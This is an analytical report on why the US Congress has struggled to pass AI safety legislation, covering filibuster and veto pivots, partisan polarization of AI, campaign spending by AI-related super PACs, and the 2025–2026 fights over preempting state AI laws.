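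A veto is harder to override in the Senate, where sponsors would need a quarter of the 44 Republicans, than in the House, where they would need about one in six. Both chambers must vote to override, so the chamber whose pivotal member is less sympathetic to a bill determines whether it can survive a veto.

In Stevenson (2026), *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, Sarah Binder, who devised the gridlock score, argued that a bill written to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more, because few senators are near the middle. If Binder is right, the 60th and 67th senators want similar things, and a bill with enough votes to beat a filibuster is close to having enough to override a veto. But such a bill might be far from what most Democrats wanted. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute thought override coalitions had become conceivable, particularly on bills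 that return power from the president to Congress. A bill creating an AI testing program run by a federal agency would not obviously do that.

Democrats might also split on an AI bill, since several of their new senators represent states that usually vote Republican. If five of them opposed the bill, its sponsors would need nine Republicans to end a filibuster and sixteen to override a veto.

### Vetoes outside the model

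In Krehbiel's model, the median legislator writes the bill and anyone can amend it. In practice, several people can stop a bill before the median legislator has any say, and a two-thirds majority does little to help if those people never allow a vote.

Committee chairs are the most common example. If the first row also included a chair who wants 2, that chair would like a modest bill but would know that the full Senate would amend it up to 5 and override the veto. The chair prefers current law at 1 to a law at 5, so the chair would hold no markup. The bill would die even though 67 senators would have voted for a stronger law than the one the chair wanted. House members can force a bill out of committee if 218 sign a discharge petition, but members of the majority party must defy their leaders to sign.

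Committee jurisdiction makes this worse for AI, because a single bill may touch commerce, national security, energy and legal liability, which belong to different committees. Each chair can ask to review the bill, and a dispute over which committee handles it can take months even if no one opposes its content. Sponsors can avoid some of these claims by writing a narrower bill, which is another way bills get weaker.

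Party leaders can use their control of the floor in a similar way. Under the Hastert rule, a House Republican custom, the Speaker holds back bills that most of the majority party opposes. The political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins built a rival theory of Congress on this kind of control. In the outgoing Senate, with 53 Republicans, the middle Republican was the 74th most pro-regulation senator if the parties line up as above. If that senator wanted 1.5, they would accept nothing above 2, and a leader who followed their wishes would block a bill at 5 that could have survived a veto. In January a Democratic leader will answer to a party whose middle member wants more regulation than the median senator does. Krehbiel's model cannot account for this effect of party control, and the change in leadership favors AI safety bills under divided government.

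A single senator can also cause long delays. The Senate does most of its routine business by unanimous consent, under which a request goes through if nobody objects. Senators once had to keep talking to hold up a bill, but today they can just object (Mesa, 2026, *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*). The leader must then schedule a vote to end debate, find 60 supporters and allow up to 30 more hours of floor time. Sometimes the leader has to do this twice, first on whether to take up the bill and again on the bill itself. A leader with a crowded calendar may decide that a bill with 90 supporters is not worth a week of floor time. Late in a session, one objection can be enough to kill a bill.

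### Ways around 60 votes

The 60-vote requirement comes from the Senate's own rules and precedents. LegBranch's *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock* calls the filibuster a fourth veto in the legislative process, which a simple majority of senators could remove. They would do this by setting a new precedent, a step known as the nuclear option. Democrats used it in 2013 for most nominations, and Republicans extended it to Supreme Court nominations in 2017.

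Senate Democrats will have enough votes to do the same for legislation, but they probably won't soon. On December 1 they reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to end the filibuster. Schumer has not committed either way since the election. Ending the filibuster would also bring little immediate benefit while Trump can veto the bills that pass. In the example, with a president at 2, removing the 60th senator's power leaves the law at 5 because the 67th senator still sets the limit.

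Democrat Jeff Merkley and Republican Steve Daines proposed a smaller change, which would keep the 60-vote threshold, cut the debate that follows from 30 hours to 12, and let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority. Adopting it would take 67 senators, and the sponsors hope to hold that vote before Daines retires. The change could help AI safety bills more than most, since the main proposals of 2026 had sponsors from both parties, but the benefit would depend on how the rule defined "bipartisan".

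Budget reconciliation is the main existing route past a filibuster. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that instructs committees to change taxes or spending, and the resulting bill can pass the Senate with 51 votes. The Byrd rule keeps other policies out of the bill. Any senator can challenge a provision that has no effect on the budget, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to its policy purpose, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

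Most AI safety duties would probably fail that test. A requirement to publish a safety framework or report an incident costs the government almost nothing, so its budget effect is incidental. Funding for a federal testing center or a tax on large training runs would have a better chance. The president can still veto a reconciliation bill, and Binder expects reconciliation to serve Democrats in 2027 as "a messaging tool, not a legislative tool". It is far more useful to a party that holds both Congress and the White House.

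The Congressional Review Act gives Congress another simple-majority procedure, for overturning recent agency regulations. The president can veto these resolutions too. Congress could use such a resolution to strike down an agency's AI rule but not to impose a duty on developers.

### Criticisms

Krehbiel's central prediction is that Congress passes fewer laws when the gridlock interval is wider. *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws* (Gray and Jenkins 2017) reports that earlier tests had not strongly supported this prediction, but finds that it holds for laws with clear ideological content. That makes sense, since a left-to-right line is little help in explaining laws that don't divide people that way. The model will therefore apply less well to AI safety if the issue has no settled place on that line, and better if the parties take opposite sides.

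Some bills are also hard to place on a single scale. The House bill by Obernolte and Trahan pairs new federal duties with preemption of state laws. A senator who wants strong rules might see it as a move up or down the scale, depending on what California and New York already require. The scale also leaves out bargains across issues. In 1988 Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, tied a filibuster over the minimum wage to the confirmation of Ronald Reagan's judicial nominees. Senate Democrats will be able to block Trump's nominees on their own in 2027, and they could offer to confirm some of them in return for his signature on a bill. Such a trade could produce a law at 5 that nobody could have predicted from the president's view of AI alone.

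A more basic problem is that the model leaves out parties. Its senators judge a bill only by its content, but a real senator may reject a bill they like because the other party would get the credit. Jones (2001), in *Party Polarization and Legislative Gridlock*, therefore studied polarization together with the number of seats each party holds. The four Republicans needed to end a filibuster might like the content of an AI bill and still block it to deny Democrats a success before the 2028 election.

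The formal model also omits lobbying, although Krehbiel used the model to give companies lobbying advice. In the 1999 article he told managers that lobbying the whole Capitol at the last minute wastes money, and that they should identify the pivotal voters. An AI company hoping to stop a bill in 2027 could concentrate on the handful of Republicans around the 60th and 67th positions. If lobbying moves those senators, their positions partly reflect industry pressure, so the pivots and the lobbying are not competing explanations for the bill's failure.

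Brady and Volden relax another assumption by recognizing that legislators often don't know what a bill will do or how voters will react. When the public is content, this uncertainty makes them cautious. When people think current policy is failing, it can lead Congress to pass a much larger change than it would have accepted with full information. Both kinds of uncertainty are high for AI, so a serious accident could change what the pivots will accept faster than any election could.

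The hardest part of applying the model to AI safety is estimating where legislators stand. Researchers usually rely on past votes and interest group ratings, but Congress has held very few votes on duties for AI developers, and a senator's record on taxes or labor may be a poor guide. Based on seat totals, the fourth and eleventh most sympathetic Republicans are likely to decide the outcome in the Senate, but nobody can yet say with much confidence who they are or how strong a bill they would support.

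## Polarization and how AI became a party issue

Krehbiel's model takes legislators' positions as given. Whether the fourth or the eleventh most sympathetic Republican senator would accept an AI safety bill depends partly on how far AI has become a party issue. Research on polarization covers how issues become partisan, but "polarization" has several meanings that people often confuse.

### Distance, hostility and single issues

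In studies of Congress, polarization usually means the distance between the parties, which researchers estimate from recorded votes. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the best-known method, NOMINATE, in the 1980s. It treats each vote as a choice between two points on a line and assumes that members usually pick the point nearer to their own position. A computer searches for the positions that best reproduce thousands of votes. Members who nearly always vote together end up close together, and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican measures how polarized a chamber is.

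These scores can't show why members vote as they do. Two parties that oppose each other out of rivalry get the same scores as two parties that disagree about policy. The scores also combine votes on every subject, so they reveal little about AI.

Polarization can also mean hostility between voters, which researchers measure with surveys. For *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), respondents rated their feelings toward Republicans and toward Democrats from 0 (extremely cold) to 100 (extremely warm). Researchers calculate what they call affective polarization by subtracting a person's warmth toward the other side from their warmth toward their own. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) applied the same subtraction to single issues and found that 1,800 Americans felt on average 47 points warmer toward people who shared their position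 than toward people who opposed it. Such hostility can stop a bill that voters in both parties like, because primary voters may punish a legislator who works with the other side.

Issue polarization is the process by which a particular issue comes to divide people along party lines. The simplest measure is the party gap, the share of Democrats who favor something minus the share of Republicans who do. A new issue can have a small party gap for years, even in a very polarized Congress.

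### Opposition for electoral advantage

Frances Lee, who wrote *The Limits of Party* with James Curry, has argued that parties often oppose each other because they compete for power, even when they have no ideological disagreement. For example, the president's party usually supplies the votes to raise the federal debt limit while the other party usually votes no, and they swap roles when the presidency changes parties.

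Lee studied Senate votes in *Beyond Ideology* (2009) and found that a large share of party conflict concerned issues not clearly connected to the size of government or to social values. Subjects also became more divisive when the president took them up, because a president's successes help one party and hurt the other. In *Insecure Majorities* (2016), she explained why conflict had grown. Democrats controlled Congress for most of the half-century before 1980, so Republicans got more from bargaining over bills than from waiting for a majority. Since then, either party has had a real chance of winning the next election, which gives each a reason to deny the other a success.

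AI offers a good test of this argument because the parties had no long-standing positions on it. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), Democrats had by February 2026 become less confident than Republicans that the US government could regulate AI effectively. The obvious explanation for this reversal is that a Republican president now runs the federal agencies, though changes at those agencies may also explain part of it.

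Some Democrats have also seen an electoral opportunity. The Bulwark's *Dems to America* described how the party first tried to win back the technology industry after it moved toward Trump, then decided to antagonize it. Senator Chris Murphy told Semafor that the AI industry "controls this White House." The writer Aaron Regunberg, quoted in The Nation (2025), called opposition to AI "electorally compelling." A Democrat could accept these electoral arguments without having a view on how to test frontier models.

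Lee's theory doesn't predict which party will take which side. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Miami Herald (2026) that concern about AI "offers real potential rewards to either party" if it can persuade voters that it has the right approach. These rewards could lead the parties to compete to pass a law, as Mayhew's account of credit-seeking legislators would predict. They could also lead the minority to block one, which Lee's work suggests is more likely when control of Congress is in doubt.

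### Early AI laws in three states

The most detailed research on how AI became partisan is *How new issues become polarized*, by Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff. It combines a survey of state legislators with case studies of AI laws that three states enacted between 2019 and 2022.

A survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 drew responses from 129 offices in 44 states, a rate of about 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators. The sample included nobody from California, which later became the first state to enact an AI safety law.

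Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed about the problem. Sixty-five percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose between two statements, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than something innovators could easily address. Forty-five percent of respondents would support requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, again with no significant party difference.

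Democrats and Republicans disagreed about what government should do. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats chose formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Another 53 percent of Republicans preferred less formal oversight, and 8 percent preferred to let the industry regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's own AI expertise.

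The sample had only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so these numbers are imprecise. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the 29-point gap over formal regulation could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 points. The survey could also easily have missed a real 15-point gap on whether to regulate now, so "no significant difference" on that question is weak evidence that the parties agree.

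The case studies show what legislators did with particular bills.

In 2019, a Republican legislator in Idaho proposed a bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing defendants before trial. The original version required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents denied that racial bias was a problem or called it theoretical, and the bill narrowly got out of committee. Its sponsor then dropped the bias requirement and argued for transparency, so that the public could inspect how the software worked. The Republican-dominated legislature passed that version unanimously. The sponsor had help from the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, whose business would shrink if courts released more defendants without bail.

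In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties voted to require companies to tell job applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews and to get their consent. A 2021 amendment required employers that relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and a Republican legislator defended it as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans still voted against it.

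In 2021, a Colorado bill on discrimination in insurance pricing required insurers to test their own systems and report the results. Insurers, their agents and chambers of commerce opposed it, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and it passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, another Colorado bill stopped police and public schools from acquiring new facial recognition tools while a working group developed rules. Six academics testified for it, and only two witnesses opposed it. Some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for this one.

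From these cases, Jacobson and colleagues identified four partisan triggers, features of a bill or its surroundings that can make legislators fall back on party loyalty:

- **Problem definition.** Legislators in both parties responded to concerns about privacy and opaque software. Describing the harm as racial bias brought back an older party dispute.
- **Policy tools.** Notices and consent attracted Republican votes, while mandates and a larger role for government put some of them off.
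- **Stakeholders.** Industry groups facing civil rights groups tended to split the parties. Academic witnesses and businesses that AI threatened, like Idaho's bail insurers, could bring them together.
- **Policy subsystem.** This means an established policy area with its own committees, lobbies and habits of conflict, such as criminal justice or insurance. A bill that falls within one can inherit its quarrels.

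Sponsors can choose which policy area to attach a bill to, a tactic the study calls subsystem shopping. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which made it harder to treat as another fight over crime.

The cases don't show how much each trigger matters, because several changed at once. In Illinois, the 2021 amendment was both stricter than the 2019 law and explicitly about race. Softer bills also don't always get Republican votes. In Colorado, Republicans opposed the insurance bill, which relied on self-testing without enforcement, while some supported the much firmer limits on facial recognition. The subject and the witnesses seem to have mattered more than strictness there, though two bills are limited evidence.

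The study also covers only laws that passed, which Jacobson and colleagues chose partly because these leave better records. A trigger powerful enough to kill a bill would therefore never appear in their cases. They acknowledge this limit, along with the small sample and narrow period. None of the bills was an AI safety bill. The survey closed before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, at a time when few legislators had heard from an AI lobbyist, and the researchers think the opportunity for bipartisan laws has since narrowed. They warn that early agreement may have been a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted weak rules as a first step and Republicans accepted them to head off stronger ones.

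### Members of Congress in 2026

Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, used public statements and proposed AI bills to sort members of Congress by their views on AI in 2026. She found enough to place 256 of the 535 members in one of three groups. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans seemed generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats seemed generally critical. Fewer than 15 percent in each party took the position more typical of the other.

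Before publishing, Mathur emailed every member to check the labels. Democratic staff objected so often to "critical" that she moved about a dozen members to "mixed". Only one Republican office asked for a change, with an aide saying the member was very positive rather than mixed. The Democrats' reluctance suggests that the party had not settled on opposing AI in 2026, whatever individual members said at hearings.

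Mathur called her method subjective, and its bigger problem as a measure of support for AI safety bills is that it captures members' attitudes to AI in general. She counted a Republican who wanted faster permits for AI infrastructure as positive and a Democrat worried about government surveillance as critical, but neither position determines how the member would vote on a bill about reporting dangerous incidents. No Republican she spoke to opposed all regulation. The analysis also leaves out more than half of Congress, and members who have said little about AI may be the easiest to persuade.

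Mathur's interviews fit Lee's finding about presidents. Democratic Representative Seth Magaziner told her that Trump's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". Republican Vince Fong called the president's leadership crucial. If Trump's position holds Republicans together, a change in it could quickly shift their views, and a Republican senator who privately favors a bill may wait for that change.

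### What voters in each party want

The public is less divided over AI than its representatives are. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), an October report for the AP-NORC research center, describes a poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and that the concern crossed party lines. Few people thought either party would handle AI better, though 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Pew had found almost the same level of concern in February, when 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

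Concern about AI is not the same as support for a particular rule. The gap between the parties grows as the questions move from the danger to the government's response:

| Question | Respondents | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (2025) | US adults | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern (2021–22) | State legislators | 76% | 70% | 6 |
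| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (2025) | US adults | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Government should regulate AI (2023) | Local officials | 84% | 68% | 16 |
| Formal regulation is better than softer oversight (2021–22) | State legislators | 67% | 38% | 29 |

The first row is from a Pew survey reposted in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), and the third is from a Gallup poll quoted in the *AI Polling Memo* (2026) by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favors regulation. The figures for local officials are from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. The table mixes different groups and years, so comparisons between rows are rough. But the two rows on state legislators come from a single survey, in which the same legislators were 6 points apart on the danger and 29 points apart on the form of regulation.

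Partisan gaps can also shrink, as one did among the local officials. In 2022, before ChatGPT, 75 percent of the Democrats among them and 43 percent of the Republicans wanted AI regulated, a gap of 32 points. A year later, Republican support had risen by 25 points and the gap had halved. A sudden advance in AI seems to have made the issue less partisan among these officials, at least for a while.

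More recent surveys suggest that Republican voters still want action. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little about AI. In May, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 77 percent of registered voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. Outside the US, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, also found that political ideology did not predict support for regulating AI, but that result pools all seven countries and could hide a party divide in one of them.

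It is harder to tell whether voters will choose candidates because of AI. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters rated AI and data centers as a major or crucial influence on their choice of congressional candidate. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, noted that more people named other concerns, including corruption and the cost of living, and judged AI's effect on the results unclear. The question also combined AI with data centers, which raise local worries about electricity and water. A Republican senator who opposed a data center to please voters might see no reward in voting for audits of AI developers.

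### Campaign money from both sides

The AI industry and its critics both spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

The largest industry network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition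 that none of it be spent on elections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and one that supports Republicans.

In *The AI factions* (2026), Kate Gage of the Higher Ground Institute counted more money from committees that favor regulation ($44.4 million) than from the industry's super PACs ($27.9 million). Her total is lower than Stan's because they used different trackers.

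Much of the money went to a single Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated Bores without getting an opponent of regulation nominated. Rogelberg (2026) reported that Lasher used his victory speech to rebuke both sides.

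After that, the committees largely avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Most of the rest of the industry's general election money supported candidates in safe seats, which makes its record look better than it was. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) described the same practice in the cryptocurrency industry, whose main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

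Leading the Future entered three competitive general elections and lost all of them. It spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, between $3.2 million and $4.8 million depending on the count, in support of the Republican Darline Graham. The Democrats backed by Public First won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, though Pete Ricketts held his Senate seat in Nebraska.

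Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, focused on defeating candidates they considered too close to the industry. The nine Republicans and one Democrat they targeted all lost. Gage cautioned that Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year, so most of those Republicans might have lost anyway.

### Does giving to both parties slow polarization?

Both large networks had a strategic reason to avoid turning AI into a party issue. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported that Leading the Future had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans, and that its stated reason was that any AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate. Public First wanted Republicans who favor safeguards to have financial support when the industry attacked them. If such Republicans win, party leaders find it harder to treat regulation as a Democratic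 cause.

Industry money can slow polarization too, but without helping safety bills. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Mathur that the industry's spending "obviously affects members of Congress", and Mathur considered fundraising one reason Democrats disliked the label "critical". If donations lead some Democrats to soften their support for strong rules, the gap between the parties will shrink, but safety bills could lose votes.

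The groups that target candidates probably push the other way. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, argued that Republican leaders and the Trump administration were at odds with most Americans on AI, and urged Democrats to take up the issue "boldly". Some Democrats objected to her group's approach because it also opposed members of their own party. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that industry groups' spending had also made AI more visible to voters. That visibility makes the issue more useful to a party looking for a line of attack.

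The election results may have done more to make AI a party issue than any of these strategies. Public First's Democrats will take their seats in January, but most of its Republicans won't, so the network's allies will be mainly in one party. Sponsors of a safety bill still need at least four Republican senators, and Republicans considering whether to join them have just seen several colleagues lose with safety money behind them. Leading the Future's defeats may offset this if they convince Republicans that the industry can't protect them. Nobody has yet separated these effects from the national swing toward Democrats. Doing so would require comparing the 2027 votes of members who got AI money with those of similar members who got none.

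### AI safety and AI discrimination

The state cases suggest that AI safety should divide the parties less than laws against AI discrimination. Neither party has a long-held position on new technical dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, but they already disagree over racial discrimination by insurers and employers. *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why*, by the consulting firm Penta Group, draws on polling by the AI Policy Institute and reports that the parties' voters were 12 points apart on requiring a safety review before companies release new models. It also notes that a House committee approved an AI security bill 29–0 in June 2026.

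But AI safety has been picking up partisan associations. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The administration also removed the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute. By September 2026, Trump's allies were attacking Anthropic and safety advocates linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk. In the terms of the state study, the problem may be new, but the people arguing for a solution are becoming identified with one side. Safety bills also rely on the kind of formal regulation that only 38 percent of Republican state legislators preferred in the survey.

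A fair comparison of party gaps would have to separate a bill's subject from its strictness. In a hypothetical chamber of 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans, a bill requiring audits for discrimination gets 57 Democratic votes and 4 Republican ones, or 95% of one party and 10% of the other, a gap of 85 points. A safety bill that only requires companies to publish a plan gets 57 and 24, a gap of 35 points, which makes safety look far less partisan. But if a safety bill that required audits got 54 and 8, its gap would be 70 points. Strictness would then account for 35 of the 50 points separating the first two bills, and subject for only 15.

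The votes would have to come from the same legislature at about the same time, because party unity on state AI bills has been rising. The comparison should also include bills that failed. Researchers could avoid some of these problems with a survey experiment that asks legislators about identical duties, described to some as protection against catastrophe and to others as protection against discrimination. If Republican support barely differed between the two descriptions, AI safety bills would appear bipartisan more because they require little than because of their subject.

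## Unified government without an AI safety law: Congress in 2025 and 2026

Congress passed no AI safety law in 2025 and 2026, although Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency. The recurring dispute was over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. The Trump administration and most Republican leaders wanted it to. Most Democrats and a minority of Republicans refused to give up the state laws unless Congress replaced them with strong federal rules.

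### The moratorium vote of July 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the budget reconciliation bill, without any federal safety rules to replace those laws. The House passed the bill 215–214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it and would have voted no. One switched vote would have defeated the bill, although Republican leaders would more likely have dropped the ban than lost the bill.

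Senate Democrats could not filibuster a reconciliation bill, so opponents of the ban turned to the Byrd rule, which bars provisions unrelated to the budget. On June 3, one senator gave notice of a point of order against the ban (Congressional Record, 2025). The senator said Congress could avoid the problem by passing national AI legislation, but saw "no appetite on the Republican side" for it. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, then tied the ban to federal broadband money, which gave it an effect on the budget. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, allowed it to stay.

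That left the decision to Republicans. By mid-June, Rand Paul of Kentucky, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri had come out against the ban, according to Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025). Susan Collins of Maine cosponsored an amendment to remove it. Those four and the 47 Democrats made 51 votes. Blackburn accepted a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on performers' voices and likenesses, but she withdrew a day later.

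On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The margin is a poor measure of how many senators disliked the ban. After four Republicans joined the Democrats, its supporters could no longer win and had nothing to gain from an unpopular vote. The split among Republicans decided the outcome, since Democrats could not have removed the ban alone.

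### The defense bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again in the autumn to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill. In November the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said he was considering adding preemption to it, and Trump publicly urged Congress to pass a single federal standard, either in that bill or separately. But senators can filibuster the defense bill, so it needed the support of at least seven Democrats, and Democratic negotiators had little reason to accept preemption without safety rules.

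Republicans were also still divided. Hawley objected again, as did Ron DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas. In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was the wrong place for preemption, and the final text left it out. The disagreement between the parties mattered more this time, because even a united Republican party would have been seven votes short in the Senate.

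On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order worked indirectly. Trump directed the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on that list could lose some broadband funding. He also directed two White House advisers to propose that Congress preempt state AI laws, except those on subjects such as child safety, data center infrastructure and a state's own use of AI. The administration also pressured state legislators directly.

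In March 2026 the White House published its proposed framework, which asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and to rely on existing agencies instead of creating a new regulator. The framework included recommendations on protecting children, but little that would bind the developers of the most capable models. It gave Democrats little reason to ignore Ted Lieu's advice to wait until after the election.

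### What preemption was worth to each side

A hypothetical example shows why it was hard to trade preemption for federal safety duties, though the trade looked natural. Suppose a Republican senator wants duties on AI developers at 2 on the earlier 0-to-10 scale, and a Democratic senator wants 7. Both expect state laws to average 4 over the next three years if there is no federal law. State laws matter nationally because every large developer does business in California or New York.

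In exchange for three years of preemption, the Republican would accept a federal law no stronger than 4, since anything stronger is worse to that senator than leaving the states alone. The Democrat would prefer leaving the states alone to any law weaker than 4. Both would accept a law of exactly 4, but neither would gain from it, so there is no deal worth making.

A deal is possible only if the senators have different expectations about state laws. If the Republican fears that state laws will average 4.5, and the Democrat thinks they will reach only 3.5, both prefer any federal law between those figures to no law. Agreement becomes easier when Republicans expect stricter state laws, for example after Illinois passes the third state frontier safety law, or when Democrats expect weaker ones. Trump's order could therefore have helped a bargain by threatening the state laws in court, but it could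 also have convinced Democrats that the administration would not enforce any federal rules they got in return.

### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

The most developed attempt at a trade came from the House. On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, with two more members from each party, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft covered "large frontier developers", defined as those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. Each would publish a framework explaining whether its models posed a catastrophic risk and how it measured that risk. The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more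 than $1 billion in property damage.

The frameworks also had to cover the security of unpublished model weights, the response to serious safety incidents, and dangers from a company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A developer that broke the safety requirements could be liable for up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office added that the bill would set federal standards for auditing and whistleblower protection, which state attorneys general could enforce.

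In return, for three years states could not pass or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The office said the draft would also preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

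Safety groups objected mainly to the preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. His group had started running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state days before the draft came out. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the bill's focus on catastrophic risk and its bipartisan sponsorship, but thought the federal rules were too weak to justify displacing state ones. Like the Democrat in the example, both compared the federal bill with what the states would otherwise do.

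The House Democrats' own AI commission rejected the draft on the day it appeared. According to Mollenkamp's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, the commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive talks. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed preemption. Ted Lieu, one of the commission's three leaders, said the commission was not speaking for the party leadership and would have its own framework ready by the end of the year, "for when Democrats are in control next year."

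Republican leaders were no more enthusiastic. Scalise, who supports preemption, said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It kept the three years of preemption and had not reached the floor by September. Trahan defended it that month as "just the start". She said it would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, in public view, instead of leaving it to the national security agencies.

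The Democratic split probably did not stop the bill, although it got more attention. The majority's leaders control the House floor, and Speaker Mike Johnson was saying in September that AI companies could regulate themselves. But the split did take away the bill's main attraction for Republicans. If Trahan could not bring many Democrats with her, the bill was no more likely to get 60 votes in the Senate than a purely Republican one, so Republican leaders had less reason to give it floor time.

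### The Senate draft

Senate Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota took part in the talks himself. He had worked with Klobuchar on an AI bill in the previous Congress, and the two were building on it with Cruz. No text ever appeared, but Reuters obtained an outline from two Senate aides and others. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized the Reuters report. The draft would have created a duty of care, a legal obligation for developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could have challenged those decisions in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

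The Senate bill went much further than the House bill, which relied on public frameworks and fines. Its sponsors were the Republican majority leader and a Republican committee chair, even though the president, also a Republican, opposed mandatory rules. Senators still disagreed about how much power the government should have, mainly over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts who would verify and test their models. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* on September 11 that the negotiators were again at odds over how far to go, although the bill was still the most likely vehicle for action that year.

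Cruz had already canceled one markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. On September 29 he told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated and that no markup could happen before the election because the two sides had not agreed on a bill. That left only the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

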